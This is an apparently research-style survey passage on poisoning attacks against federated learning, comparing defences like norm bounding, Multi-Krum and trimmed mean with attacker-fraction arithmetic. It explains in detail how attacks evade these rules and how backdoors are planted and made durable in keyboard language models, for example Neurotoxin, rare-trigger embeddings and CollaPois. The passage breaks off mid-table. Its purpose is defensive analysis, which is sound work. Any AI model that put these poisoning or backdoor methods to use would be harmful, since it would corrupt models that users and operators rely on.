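Norm bounding, which limits the length of each update, is the simplest of many aggregation rules that researchers have proposed in place of plain averaging. An update's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared parameters. Most of the other rules compare the updates in a cohort with each other and remove any that look unusual. These filters have stronger mathematical guarantees, but norm bounding suits production systems better because it handles one update at a time and needs no estimate of how many attackers are in the round.

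### Four rules on the same seven updates

Suppose seven clients train a model with a single parameter. Six honest clients send +0.7, +0.9, +1.0, +1.0, +1.1 and +1.3, which average +1.0. The seventh client is malicious and sends −7.0, which lowers the plain average to −0.14.

- Norm bounding shrinks any update longer than a limit L to length L, then averages. With L = 1.5, −7.0 becomes −1.5, and the result is (6.0 − 1.5)/7 = 0.64.
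- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. Here that is 1.0.
- The trimmed mean discards the m largest and m smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, where m is the number of malicious clients in the round. With m = 1 it drops −7.0 and +1.3, and the result is 0.94.
- Multi-Krum keeps or rejects whole updates. Each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, in this case four. The update −7.0 scores about 250, and no honest update scores more than 0.38. If the server averages the four updates with the lowest scores, the result is 1.0.

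Definitions of Multi-Krum vary. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' version, the server picks the best update, removes it and scores the rest again. In *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), the server scores all updates once. Both versions give 1.0 here.

Norm bounding does worst in this example because one client in seven is malicious and the rule makes no attempt to find that client.

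The rules also have different drawbacks when nobody attacks. The accuracies below are Shejwalkar and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients. In the last column, d is the number of parameters and n is the cohort size.

| Rule | Accuracy without an attack | Work per round grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.6% | dn |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% | dn |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | dn log n |
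| Median | 84.2% | dn log n |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | dn² |
| Krum | 46.9% | dn² |

Shejwalkar and colleagues give the computation for averaging and norm bounding as d per update. Krum, the older version of Multi-Krum, keeps only one client's update and discards the rest, which hurts the model badly when clients have different data.

The trimmed mean is slower than averaging because the server has to sort the clients' values for every parameter, and Multi-Krum is slower still because it compares every pair of updates. With 10 million parameters and 6,500 clients, averaging takes about 65 billion additions. The trimmed mean takes about 13 times as many operations, and Multi-Krum takes about 6,500 times as many, or roughly 420 trillion.

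Shejwalkar and colleagues write that such computing demands rule out these methods in production, where cohorts can reach 5,000 clients. That seems too strong for models this small, because one modern data-centre GPU could compare all the pairs of updates in well under a minute, and a round of training for the Japanese Gboard model took about 18 minutes on average. Memory is a bigger problem, because a server that averages can add each update to a running total and discard it, but one that sorts or compares updates has to hold all of them, about 260 gigabytes in this example. In Zhang and colleagues' timings on a small digit-recognition model, Krum, Multi-Krum and the median were among a group of rules that took 15 to 53 times as long as averaging. The slowest defence they timed, DeepSight, took 1.7 million times as long.

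### Why norm bounding works when attackers are rare

Suppose m of the n clients in a cohort are malicious. After norm bounding, none of their updates is longer than L, so even if they all point the same way, their sum is at most mL long. Dividing by n gives

attackers' push in one round ≤ (m/n)·L

The average value of m is nM, so the expected push per round is at most M·L, whatever the size of the cohort. If M is 0.01 per cent, the expected push is at most a ten-thousandth of L, the length of the longest update that one client may send. An attacker can't exceed this bound by scaling up an update, even by a factor of 10²⁰, because the limit L still applies.

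Honest clients' updates also move the model. If their average update has length p, attackers can cancel it only when M·L is at least (1 − M)·p. In the example, p is 1.0 and L is 1.5, so the attackers would need 40 per cent of the clients. In models with millions of parameters, honest clients' updates agree much less than in the example, so p is far smaller than L. But even if p were a hundredth of L, attackers would need about 1 per cent of the clients.

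If the limit L is five times the length of a typical honest update, a malicious client can have as much influence as five honest ones. If L is too low, the server also shrinks honest updates, which slows training.

Late in training, p becomes small because the honest clients have little left to correct, and a steady push in one direction could start to accumulate. PoisonedFL tries to exploit this. If honest clients undo a share k of any displacement in each round, the drift stops at ML/k, where their correction equals the push. With M at 0.01 per cent and k at 1 per cent, that is a hundredth of L. In directions where honest data hardly constrains the model, k is close to zero and the displacement can grow to TML after T rounds. Small movements in those directions do little harm to accuracy, which is why honest clients don't correct them.

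TML therefore roughly measures the most that attackers can do against norm bounding, if the server adds the averaged update without enlarging it.

| Setting | Attacker fraction | Rounds | Largest total push | Reported result under norm bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run as long as the Japanese Gboard model's | 0.01% | 3,000 | 0.3 L | None |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, FEMNIST | 1% | 500 | 5 L | Loss below 1 point |
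| Shejwalkar and colleagues, long test | 0.1% | 5,000 | 5 L | Loss below 5 points |
| PoisonedFL, standard set-up | 17% | 6,000 or more | at least 1,000 L | Accuracy of 4 to 29% |

The attackers in PoisonedFL could push the model at least 200 times as far as those in the critics' experiments. This explains much of why the critics found norm bounding sufficient while Xie and colleagues found it useless, though the comparison is only approximate because the limits differ between experiments.

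Here M is the attackers' share of the clients the server selects. Hijacked phones that ignore the limits on how often they may take part would make up a larger share of the selected clients than of all clients. The calculation also assumes that someone other than the attacker applies the limit.

### How attackers adapt to a rule

An update of −7.0 is easy to filter out, so an attacker who knows the rule would instead send the most harmful update that the rule still accepts. Against Multi-Krum in the example, that update is just above +0.8. It is so close to several honest updates that the server keeps it in place of +1.1, and the result falls from 1.0 to about 0.93. The effect is small, but the attacker can repeat it whenever the server selects the malicious client.

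One refinement of this idea is Little Is Enough, an attack by Baruch and colleagues (2019). The attacker averages the honest updates it can see and shifts each parameter of that average by z standard deviations. It chooses z so that enough honest updates lie further from the average to make the malicious ones look moderate. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, 12 malicious clients in a cohort of 50 can use a z of about 0.34.

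With one or two malicious clients in 50, the formula gives no harmful shift. If M is 0.1 per cent, a cohort of 50 contains three or more malicious clients about once in 50,000 rounds. An attacker could ignore the formula and pick a larger z, but the malicious updates would then no longer blend in with the honest ones, as the attack requires.

Fang and colleagues (2020) reverse the sign of the average honest update on each parameter, then search for a step size that gets past the rule in use. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) choose a direction that suits the dataset and look for the largest step that the rule accepts. For an attacker who doesn't know the rule, they designed Min-Max, which keeps the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. This gives the attacker more room when the honest clients' data differs more.

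The 2022 study added projected gradient ascent. The attacker trains the model to make more errors to find a harmful direction, then shortens the resulting update to the length of an ordinary one. Next, the attacker tries a range of scaling factors, applying the server's aggregation rule to the updates it knows, and keeps the factor that moves the result furthest from the average of the honest updates. Against norm bounding, the attacker doesn't need to search because the best update has length L.

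Data poisoners can adapt too, by adjusting how much false data they use. On FEMNIST, honest clients averaged about 24 examples. Multi-Krum rejected most malicious updates trained on even slightly more than that, and it accepted most malicious updates only when the attacker used about ten examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore tried amounts between half and three times the honest average against Multi-Krum. Against norm bounding and the trimmed mean, they used as much false data as possible.

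*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) attacks four newer defences in the same way, with updates that stay just inside each one's clipping or filtering limit. One of these defences is centred clipping, which is similar to norm bounding but measures an update's distance from the previous round's result. The malicious update is as long as the limit allows, so the server never shortens it. The attackers' combined push still stays within the bound of (m/n)·L, which already assumes that they use the full length. The paper's threat model allows almost half of all clients to be malicious, so the bound permits a large push.

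### What the 2022 tests found

No attack reduced accuracy by more than 1 point under norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean when the fraction of compromised clients was one that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical (0.1 per cent for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning). This held on all three datasets. At 1 per cent, the study reports losses below 1 point for every rule and dataset in one passage, but for "most of the settings" in another.

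This is better evidence than the study's results for plain averaging. One per cent of clients is 10 on CIFAR-10, 50 on Purchase and 340 on FEMNIST, so the result doesn't depend on how the simulation treated a tenth of a client. A single capped update also cannot wreck the model in one round, so scoring each run by its best round, as the study does, is unlikely to hide a sudden collapse.

The results of the shorter runs could still conceal a slow decline in accuracy. The most useful check is a longer test, which ran the strongest model poisoning attack on each rule for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of clients malicious. Accuracy kept rising under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, but fell by less than 5 points under norm bounding. That loss was larger than in the shorter runs with 1 per cent of clients malicious, where accuracy fell by under 1 point, although the largest total push the malicious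 clients could exert on FEMNIST was the same. The difference may be due to the scoring.

A loss of nearly 5 points would be serious by the study's standard. However, 0.1 per cent is ten times the study's ceiling for model poisoning. At 0.01 per cent, attackers would need 50,000 rounds to push the model as far. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* estimates that training runs last up to 10,000 rounds.

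With 10 per cent of clients malicious, the more elaborate rules lost their advantage. The trimmed mean did worse than norm bounding on FEMNIST and about the same on CIFAR-10, even though in theory it should withstand up to 25 per cent malicious clients. In Mozaffari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, also with 10 per cent of clients compromised, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum lost more accuracy than norm bounding with a strict limit.

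A rough calculation shows how trimming can help attackers. Suppose the malicious tenth of the clients send very low values for every parameter. The server discards those values and an equal number of the highest ones, which all come from honest clients. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the average of what remains is about 0.21 standard deviations too low on every parameter. Over the whole model, that shift is about a fifth of the distance between a typical honest update and the honest average. Norm bounding with a limit about equal to that full distance would let the attackers shift the average only half as far. In the long test at 0.1 per cent, however, trimming did better than norm bounding, so neither rule is better in all conditions.

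### Capping each client's data

A server can weaken data poisoning without changing the aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues propose limiting how many examples each client may train on, because a data poisoner gains influence mainly by adding more false data. On FEMNIST, an honest client with 20 examples takes 10 training steps, while a malicious client with 20,000 false examples takes 10,000. A limit of 100 examples per client would reduce the malicious client to 50 steps.

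The study varied the amount of false data from one to 10,000 times the average amount of data held by an honest client. More false data did slightly more damage, but with realistic amounts the damage was negligible under all the robust rules. The study gives conflicting accounts of the damage under plain averaging.

The cap is easy to enforce because the app on the phone can stop training after 100 examples, and a data poisoner by definition does not modify the app. This works under secure aggregation, even though the server cannot see how much data a phone holds, and it adds almost no overhead. The cap gives no protection against an attacker who has replaced the app, and it discards some honest data from heavy users.

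Shejwalkar and colleagues also suggest requiring a minimum amount of data per client, since honest clients with more data produce better updates. The evidence for this is weaker, because they found no clear relation between the average size of honest clients' datasets and the damage from attacks when 1 per cent of clients were malicious.

### How many attackers should the server expect?

The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum both require the server to set m, the number of malicious clients in the round. Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025), in *FLAegis*, point out that this number is hard to know in practice. Shejwalkar and colleagues define m as the actual number of compromised clients in the round. If their simulations followed that definition, the server had the exact value of m, which a real server would not have.

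Random selection makes the problem worse because the number of malicious clients changes from round to round. If M is 0.1 per cent and the cohort has 5,000 clients, a round contains five malicious clients on average. The server has to set m to 16 for a 99 per cent chance that no round in 500 contains more than m malicious clients. The trimmed mean then discards only 32 of 5,000 values for each parameter, which is a small loss in a cohort this large.

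In a small simulation with many attackers, the same precaution leaves very few values to average. In Allouah and colleagues' example with 150 clients, a cohort of 26 has to tolerate 11 attackers over 500 rounds, so a trimmed mean would discard 22 of the 26 values and average the remaining four. Over 1,500 rounds, a cohort of 29 has to tolerate 13 attackers, which would leave three values.

The greater danger in production is a wrong guess about M. A server that expects 0.01 per cent might set m to 5 for a cohort of 5,000. If the true fraction is 0.1 per cent, more than five malicious clients are in the cohort in 38 per cent of rounds. The trimmed mean then leaves at least one malicious value in the average, and nothing limits the size of that value, so an attacker who sends 10²⁰ can ruin the parameter. Norm bounding degrades gradually, because twice as many attackers as the server expected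 can push at most twice as far. Like norm bounding, the median needs no estimate of m. It tolerates any number of attackers below half the cohort, though they can still shift it within the range of honest values.

Attackers can also deliberately vary how many of their clients attack in each round. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers malicious clients that decide independently in each round whether to attack or behave honestly. A fixed threshold then removes too many updates when few clients attack and too few when many do. *EnCAgg* instead groups similar updates and looks for the group that contains clients already known to be honest. The server needs at least two such clients. A hospital consortium might be able to name two trusted members, but an operator with millions of anonymous phones would probably have to place its own devices in every cohort.

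Defences that judge clients by their behaviour over many rounds work poorly when a typical phone takes part only a few times. Allouah and colleagues make this point about methods that use a client's earlier updates to reduce the noise in its later ones.

Any filter may also remove honest people who differ from the majority, as Allouah and colleagues acknowledge. For example, once FLAegis detects an attack, it sorts clients into two groups and flags the smaller one as potentially malicious. In a keyboard app, speakers of a minority dialect could end up in that group.

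### Filtering updates that the server cannot see

Secure aggregation rules out most of these methods, because a server with access only to the sum of the updates cannot sort or compare them. Norm bounding doesn't require comparing clients' updates, so each phone can scale down its own update before masking it. The server then needs a way to check that a hijacked phone has not skipped this step.

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2023) designed *RoFL* for this purpose. Each client sends its hidden update with a cryptographic proof that the update's norm is within a limit. The server can check the proof without learning anything else about the update. In the example with seven clients and a limit of 1.5, a client hiding −7.0 could not produce a valid proof, so the server would reject its contribution. The proof has to be tied to the hidden update, or an attacker could prove that one update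 is short and send another. The norm check restores the bound of (m/n)·L, but it does not make median or Multi-Krum filtering possible.

A server could also add up the updates in small groups and filter the group totals. With 6,500 clients in 65 groups of 100 and M at 0.1 per cent, about six groups would contain a malicious client, and a median of the 65 group averages could tolerate that. This weakens privacy, because the server would learn the sum of each group's 100 updates instead of only the sum of all 6,500. Grouping also works poorly when attackers are common, since one malicious client can spoil its whole group.

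Google's trusted execution environments for Gboard avoid the problem because the program inside them applies the limit itself. That program handles each client's data separately, so a rule that compares clients would need a different design.

### What federated learning software offers

Chen and colleagues compared 14 federated learning platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. All 14 support federated averaging, but only three list a defence against poisoning. IBM's platform lists Krum. Alibaba's FedScope and the academic platform Flower list both Krum and Bulyan, which adds a trimming step to Krum. Six of the 14 platforms are only simulators. Of the eight that can run real deployments, two list a defence.

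Chen and colleagues attribute the low adoption to complexity, computing demands and the need for extra infrastructure. Lost accuracy is probably another reason. In the 2022 study, Krum, the only defence on IBM's list, reached 46.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack, compared with 86.6 per cent for plain averaging. Companies whose data resemble one another's might lose much less, but an engineer who tried Krum on typical phone data would have good reason to stop using it.

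The survey probably understates how common norm bounding is. Twelve of the platforms offer differential privacy, which normally includes a cap on the size of each client's update. Chen and colleagues list differential privacy as a privacy feature, so Google's TensorFlow Federated appears in the table with no protection against poisoning. Yet Google's keyboard models have used such a cap for years. The survey covers what the software offers and has little information about which options users turn on.

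### Newer benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, FLPoison, tests 17 defences against 15 attacks, with all clients taking part in every round. The next table shows average accuracy under eight model poisoning attacks. The first two columns of results combine several set-ups, and the last covers the one closest to ordinary federated learning. In that set-up, 20 clients, four of them malicious, have uneven data and train for several steps. The DnC defence finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes the updates furthest along it.

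| Rule | MNIST, all set-ups | CIFAR-10, all set-ups | CIFAR-10, uneven data, 4 of 20 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 56.8% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 67.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 64.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 71.5% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 71.0% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 75.4% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |

Norm bounding beats the trimmed mean in all three columns and Multi-Krum in two, which supports the critics' view that a rule that takes little compute can match ones that take much more. With this many attackers, though, DnC and FLTrust both do better than norm bounding in all three columns. DnC took 735 times as long as averaging in the benchmark's timings, and FLTrust requires the server to have clean data resembling the clients' own.

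Crude attacks sometimes did more damage than subtle ones. On CIFAR-10, random noise lowered average accuracy across the defences from 71.2 to 50.3 per cent, about as much as the attack by Fang and colleagues. The Little Is Enough attack lowered it only to 70.1 per cent, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small shift that its formula produced. On MNIST, Little Is Enough lowered accuracy by more than 37 points, so a defence that stops it on one dataset may fail on another.

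Four malicious clients in 20 is 200 times the 2022 study's ceiling for data poisoning and 2,000 times its ceiling for model poisoning. The main XFED test from 2026 also had 20 per cent malicious clients, and accuracy fell by 40 points or more under Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. These results are therefore compatible with the critics' finding that simple rules are enough for a huge population of phones. They matter more for a consortium of 20 organisations, where every member takes part in each round and a single dishonest member is 5 per cent of the total.

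## Do backdoors need fewer malicious clients?

A backdoor can need far fewer malicious clients than an untargeted attack, because most honest clients never train on the inputs it targets. An attacker who wants to make a keyboard's suggestions worse for everyone has to counteract the updates from every honest phone, while one who wants to change the suggestion after a single rare phrase mainly has to outweigh the updates from people who type that phrase. We can therefore learn little about backdoors from tests in which simple defences stopped untargeted attacks.

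Norm bounding protects less against backdoors than against untargeted attacks. It is weakest where honest clients' data barely constrain the model, because small malicious updates can add up there over thousands of rounds. The resulting changes are well suited to a backdoor but useless for an untargeted attack.

### Competition over a rare phrase

Suppose a keyboard runs on a million phones, of which 1,000 (0.1 per cent) are malicious. The attacker wants it to suggest a certain brand after a phrase that only 0.5 per cent of honest users ever type. That is 4,995 of the 999,000 honest phones. The attacker therefore controls 1,000 of the 5,995 phones with any data on the phrase, or about one in six. If h is the share of honest clients whose data bear on the trigger, the effective attacker fraction is

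M / (M + h·(1 − M))

| Honest clients with relevant data, h | M = 0.01% | M = 0.1% | M = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

The formula is rough and could err in either direction. A malicious phone can fill its whole training set with the phrase, while an honest user may type it once in a thousand sentences, so each malicious phone probably has more influence than an honest one on how the model handles the phrase. But phones that never see the phrase still change parameters that the backdoor relies on, because a neural network uses many of the same parameters for different sentences.

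Random selection leaves the ratio unchanged on average. In the example, a cohort of 6,500 contains about 6.5 malicious phones and 32 honest ones that use the phrase. With a cohort of 50, about three in four rounds include neither kind of phone.

A rarer trigger also reaches fewer people. In the example, the brand appears for about 5,000 users in a million. A trigger that nobody types has no effect unless the attacker can put it into the model's input, as a spammer can by writing the message that a spam filter classifies.

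### The dispute over backdoors, 2018 to 2020

Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a next-word model with 10 million parameters on posts from 83,293 Reddit users, selecting 100 users per round. One of their backdoors made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The attacker used model replacement, and the server did not limit the length of updates. A single malicious update raised backdoor accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output, to almost 100 per cent. With eight malicious clients, or 0.01 per cent of the total, backdoor accuracy averaged 50 per cent over 100 rounds.

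That average looks slightly too high for random selection. Eight clients would fill about one of the 10,000 places in 100 rounds, with a 38 per cent chance that the server would select none of them. Even if the backdoor worked perfectly from the first malicious update, the expected average would be about 36 per cent. The reported 50 per cent may reflect lucky draws, but one update was clearly enough to plant the backdoor when nothing limited the update's length.

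Attackers who could only falsify data needed many more clients to do as well. The paper's introduction gives 400 clients, about 0.5 per cent, but its results section gives 2.5 per cent, or roughly 2,100.

In these experiments, honest clients had little or no data that contradicted the backdoor. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested a backdoor that honest clients' data could contradict. The model read handwritten digits from 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted it to read the sevens of 30 chosen writers as ones, but honest clients could hold the same sevens with correct labels. The paper tested the attack with 3.3 per cent of clients malicious, an average of one attacker per round, and with 0.33 per cent, an average of one every ten rounds.

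In the experiments, the backdoor's success depended largely on the fraction of clients that were malicious, and declined when that fraction fell below 1 per cent. Norm bounding was an effective defence. In most rounds, 90 per cent of honest updates had a norm below 2, and a limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, even with a malicious client in every round. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding a little random noise to the model made up for much of the shortfall.

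The digit results only partly carried over to text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the digit experiment and reached a backdoor accuracy of about 88 per cent without a defence and 16 per cent with norm bounding and noise. On three Reddit backdoors, norm bounding left a backdoor accuracy of 60 to 70 per cent. In classifying tweets as positive or negative, norm bounding left 43 per cent, and adding noise lowered that only to 35 per cent.

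In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues replied to Sun and colleagues with backdoors on rare inputs, which they call edge cases. One taught a classifier of small photographs to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The training set contains many aeroplanes but none in Southwest's colours, so honest clients had almost no data to correct the error. Other backdoors used sentences about Athens, tweets naming the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos, and sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records.

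Their five tasks had between 200 and 80,000 clients, with 10 to 100 per round. They report that the attacks work if 0.5 to 1 per cent of clients are malicious. Less frequent participation slowed the attack, but the model still learned the backdoor if training ran long enough. In a population of 200, however, 0.5 per cent is a single client, which makes up a tenth of the cohort whenever the server selects it. In a large cohort, the same percentage of malicious clients would have far less weight per round.

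The two groups' results are compatible because the groups tested opposite ends of the range of h. Nearly everyone writes sevens, so most of the population worked against the attacker in the digit experiment. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, no honest client had any of the edge-case examples, so h was zero. When they gave honest clients half of those examples with correct labels, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong, and it weakened further when honest clients held 90 per cent.

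Some of these attacks used only data poisoning, which got past norm bounding when the attacker used the right mixture of ordinary and edge-case examples. Wang and colleagues suggest this worked because the attacker added only a small part of the backdoor each time. Krum and Multi-Krum stopped data poisoning on the photographs, but they also disadvantaged honest clients. When ten honest clients held correctly labelled Southwest planes, Krum never selected any of their updates.

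Inspecting the finished model is not a general solution either. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, any network open to adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that cause an error) can also be given a backdoor. They also proved that finding every backdoor is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work on all networks. A company can still test for specific phrases it expects an attacker to choose.

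### How long a backdoor lasts

A backdoor has to last until the company releases the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works for even one round, but that standard is too low for Gboard, whose users never see the model during training. Once the attacker stops taking part, updates from honest clients overwrite the parameters that hold the backdoor.

How long a backdoor lasts depends on how often honest clients change those parameters. In the Reddit model, 94 per cent of the parameters are word embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a word. A client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data, so backdoors with unusual trigger sentences tended to last. One that completed the common phrase "like driving" with "Jeep" faded sooner, though it still worked for more than 20 rounds after a single update.

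*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) turned this observation into an attack. The attacker identifies the small share of the shared model's parameters that changed most in the previous round and trains the backdoor using only the others, which honest clients are less likely to overwrite. This works because most of the length of an ordinary update lies in relatively few parameters.

A backdoor's lifespan is the number of rounds after the attack for which its accuracy stayed above 50 per cent. The server used norm bounding throughout. The triggers below are phrases about people of a given skin colour, which the backdoored model completes with an insult.

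| Reddit experiment | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger, 10 clients per round | 78 rounds | 123 rounds |
| Two-word trigger, 10 clients per round | 54 rounds | 93 rounds |
| One-word trigger, 10 clients per round | 32 rounds | 122 rounds |
| Three-word trigger, 100 clients per round | 56 rounds | 154 rounds |

Noise reduced Neurotoxin's advantage. In one test, it cut the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41 and that of the ordinary backdoor from 17 to 13. The parameters Neurotoxin uses, which change little during normal training, receive as much noise as the rest.

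The attacker fractions in this study need careful reading because they include rounds with no attacker. Zhang and colleagues describe their weakest attacker as poisoning about 0.2 per cent of the system, because it sent 40 of up to 22,000 updates. But during the attack, one of the ten clients in every round was malicious. If clients were selected at random, an attacker with 0.2 per cent of them would appear in only about one round in 50. In the experiment with 100 clients per round, the attacker sent 150 of 300,000 updates, or 0.05 per cent, but supplied 1 per cent of the updates in each round it joined.

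We can roughly estimate how much this concentration helps. If we treat Neurotoxin's lifespan of 154 rounds as a half-life, honest clients removed about 0.45 per cent of the backdoor each round. Over 150 attacked rounds, the attacker could have moved the model by about 1.1 L, where L is the limit on an update's length. If clients were selected at random and the backdoor faded at the same rate, the displacement would level off at about 0.2 L for an M of 0.1 per cent and 0.02 L for an M of 0.01 per cent. On this estimate, a realistic number of hijacked phones could not plant the same backdoor. However, the trigger consisted of common words, and honest clients would correct a rarer trigger more slowly.

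Later experiments also qualify the claim that these backdoors last. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) benchmarked backdoor attacks and defences in *BackFed*. They found that the durability of Neurotoxin and a similar attack, Chameleon, depended on whether the malicious clients trained on the same dataset. With different datasets, the attackers chose different parameters, some of which honest clients used. *BackFed* also reports that the original Neurotoxin experiments trained and tested the backdoor on the same data, which probably made the results look better than they should.

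If the server takes larger steps, the model forgets a backdoor faster but also learns it faster during the attack. Dao and colleagues recommend a server learning rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) found that higher learning rates on honest clients also made backdoors easier to remove. Both studies assumed that 10 per cent of clients were malicious.

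A backdoor's durability matters less when cohorts are large. If 0.01 per cent of phones are malicious and the server selects 6,500 per round, at least one malicious phone takes part in almost half of all rounds, including the last ones before release. These phones would keep reinforcing a backdoor that fades in 50 rounds, although each would have little weight.

### Rare words

A trigger word that honest clients never use is the clearest case of a backdoor without competing honest updates. Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, used meaningless tokens such as "cf" and "bb". Their attacker first trains normally, then changes only the trigger's embedding until any text containing the trigger gets the chosen label. Honest clients send changes close to zero for that embedding, so averaging shrinks the malicious change but honest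 updates don't counteract it.

The other parameters keep changing, so the attacker has to find an embedding that will still work in later versions of the model. Yoo and Kwak trained the embedding against several shared models that the attacker had received in earlier rounds. This raised final backdoor accuracy by 1 to 10 points.

They report over 90 per cent backdoor accuracy with 0.1 per cent of clients malicious on SST2, a task that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. On 20Newsgroups, which sorts messages by topic, 0.3 per cent gave what they call adequate performance. But both tasks had only 100 clients, and the server selected ten per round, so 0.1 per cent is a tenth of a client. The researchers matched the expected frequency by having one malicious client take part every 100 rounds. In a run of 200 rounds, that means about two malicious updates, each making up a tenth of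 the updates in its round.

Two updates of that weight are impressively few for an attack, but they are not equivalent to 0.1 per cent of a large population. With 5,000 clients per round, each malicious update would change the model much less, and the attackers would need many rounds to have the same effect. Yoo and Kwak acknowledge that the malicious share may be far smaller in systems with more than 10,000 clients.

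Norm bounding hardly reduced final backdoor accuracy at limits that left normal accuracy intact. In that test, 1 per cent of clients were malicious for 50 rounds, so they could move the model by at most about 0.5 L in total (before server momentum, which enlarged honest and malicious updates alike). A run of 3,000 rounds with 0.01 per cent of clients malicious allows only slightly less, 0.3 L. We therefore can't dismiss a rare-word backdoor at 0.01 per cent with the argument that works for untargeted attacks, although the limits and models differ too much for this comparison to prove that the backdoor would work.

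The median stopped the attack because most clients send a change near zero for the trigger, so the middle value is also near zero. A client with no relevant data only dilutes the backdoor under averaging, but under the median it helps block any change. The attack regained noticeable strength only when 20 per cent of clients were malicious. The defence took four to five times as long as averaging, even when the researchers applied it only to the embeddings. It would presumably also stop a keyboard from learning any new word that fewer than half of the cohort use. Yoo and Kwak started from a language model that had already learned its vocabulary, so their experiments would not reveal this problem.

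Making a model produce a specific text was harder than making it change a label. When 3 per cent of clients were malicious, a headline-writing model output the attacker's chosen fake headline exactly for 63 per cent of triggered inputs. With 5 per cent malicious, it did so for 85 per cent.

In Google's newer design for Gboard, the server computes every update, so the attacker would be unable to train one embedding on its own. An attacker could still upload text that repeats a rare phrase, much as Wang and colleagues' data poisoners trained on edge-case examples.

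### Federated recommender systems

An attacker also faces little competition in a recommender system, which predicts what each user will want to buy, read or watch. In a common federated design, each user's phone keeps a private list of numbers describing that user's tastes, and the shared model holds a similar list for every item. A phone mainly changes the numbers for items its owner has bought or viewed, so very few other users' updates compete with those of an attacker promoting an obscure product.

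Suppose a shop has a million users and the attacker controls 100 of them, or 0.01 per cent. If 50 honest users have bought the product, two-thirds of the clients with data on it are malicious. If 100,000 honest users have bought it, only 0.1 per cent are. The attacker's influence thus varies by a factor of several hundred within one system, depending on the product.

Some training methods lead more honest phones to oppose the attacker, often by having each phone treat randomly chosen items as things its owner did not want. If each honest phone draws 100 such items from a catalogue of 100,000, about 1,000 phones will push any given product down. The attacker's effective share for the obscure product then falls from 67 to about 9 per cent, which is still about 900 times the attacker's share of the population.

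Limiting the length of the whole update may not help much, because an honest phone spreads its changes over many items while a malicious one can put its whole allowed length into one. A separate limit for each item would be more useful. The median would fail here for the same reason as with rare words. Most phones have nothing to contribute about most items, so the shared model would hardly learn.

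An attacker can promote an item without a hidden trigger, and the seller profits directly if the system recommends it to more people. In Yoo and Kwak's backdoor example, the attacker instead uploads an article containing the trigger words, and a news recommender shows it to users whatever its real topic. The trigger can be rare because the attacker supplies the input, so users never have to type it.

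### The lowest attacker fractions tested

Most recent work does not test small attacker fractions. The main exception from 2025 is *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, by Lai, Khalil and colleagues. They tested malicious shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 per cent, using 5,600 clients for a text task and 3,400 for handwritten characters, with 1 per cent of clients randomly selected each round.

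In their attack, CollaPois, the attacker first trains a complete model X that contains the backdoor. Each malicious client then sends

ψ·(X − w)

where w is the current shared model and ψ is a random number between 0.9 and 1. The malicious updates all pull towards the same model, while honest updates partly cancel out because the clients' data differ. The attack doesn't need to multiply the update by the cohort size.

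With 1 per cent of clients malicious and no defence, the backdoor's average success rate on handwritten characters was 91 per cent. With 0.5 per cent malicious and a robust aggregation rule, the success rate exceeded 70 per cent for the most affected 15 per cent of honest clients, but the average across all honest clients may have been much lower. Results for individual clients are still useful because an attacker could benefit from a backdoor that works on only one phone in seven.

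Lai and colleagues argue that attackers need fewer clients when honest clients' data differ more, but the effect in their main results is small. Average success fell from 83 to 80 per cent as the data went from extremely uneven to nearly uniform. Their formula for the minimum number of malicious clients is also unreliable when malicious clients are a small fraction of the total. It gives zero when the typical angle between honest and malicious updates reaches about 81 degrees, and a negative number beyond that.

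The next table lists the smallest malicious share that each study used, with the result closest to it.

| Study | Population | Cohort | Smallest malicious share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | 83,293 | 100 | 0.01% | 50% average success, no limit on updates |
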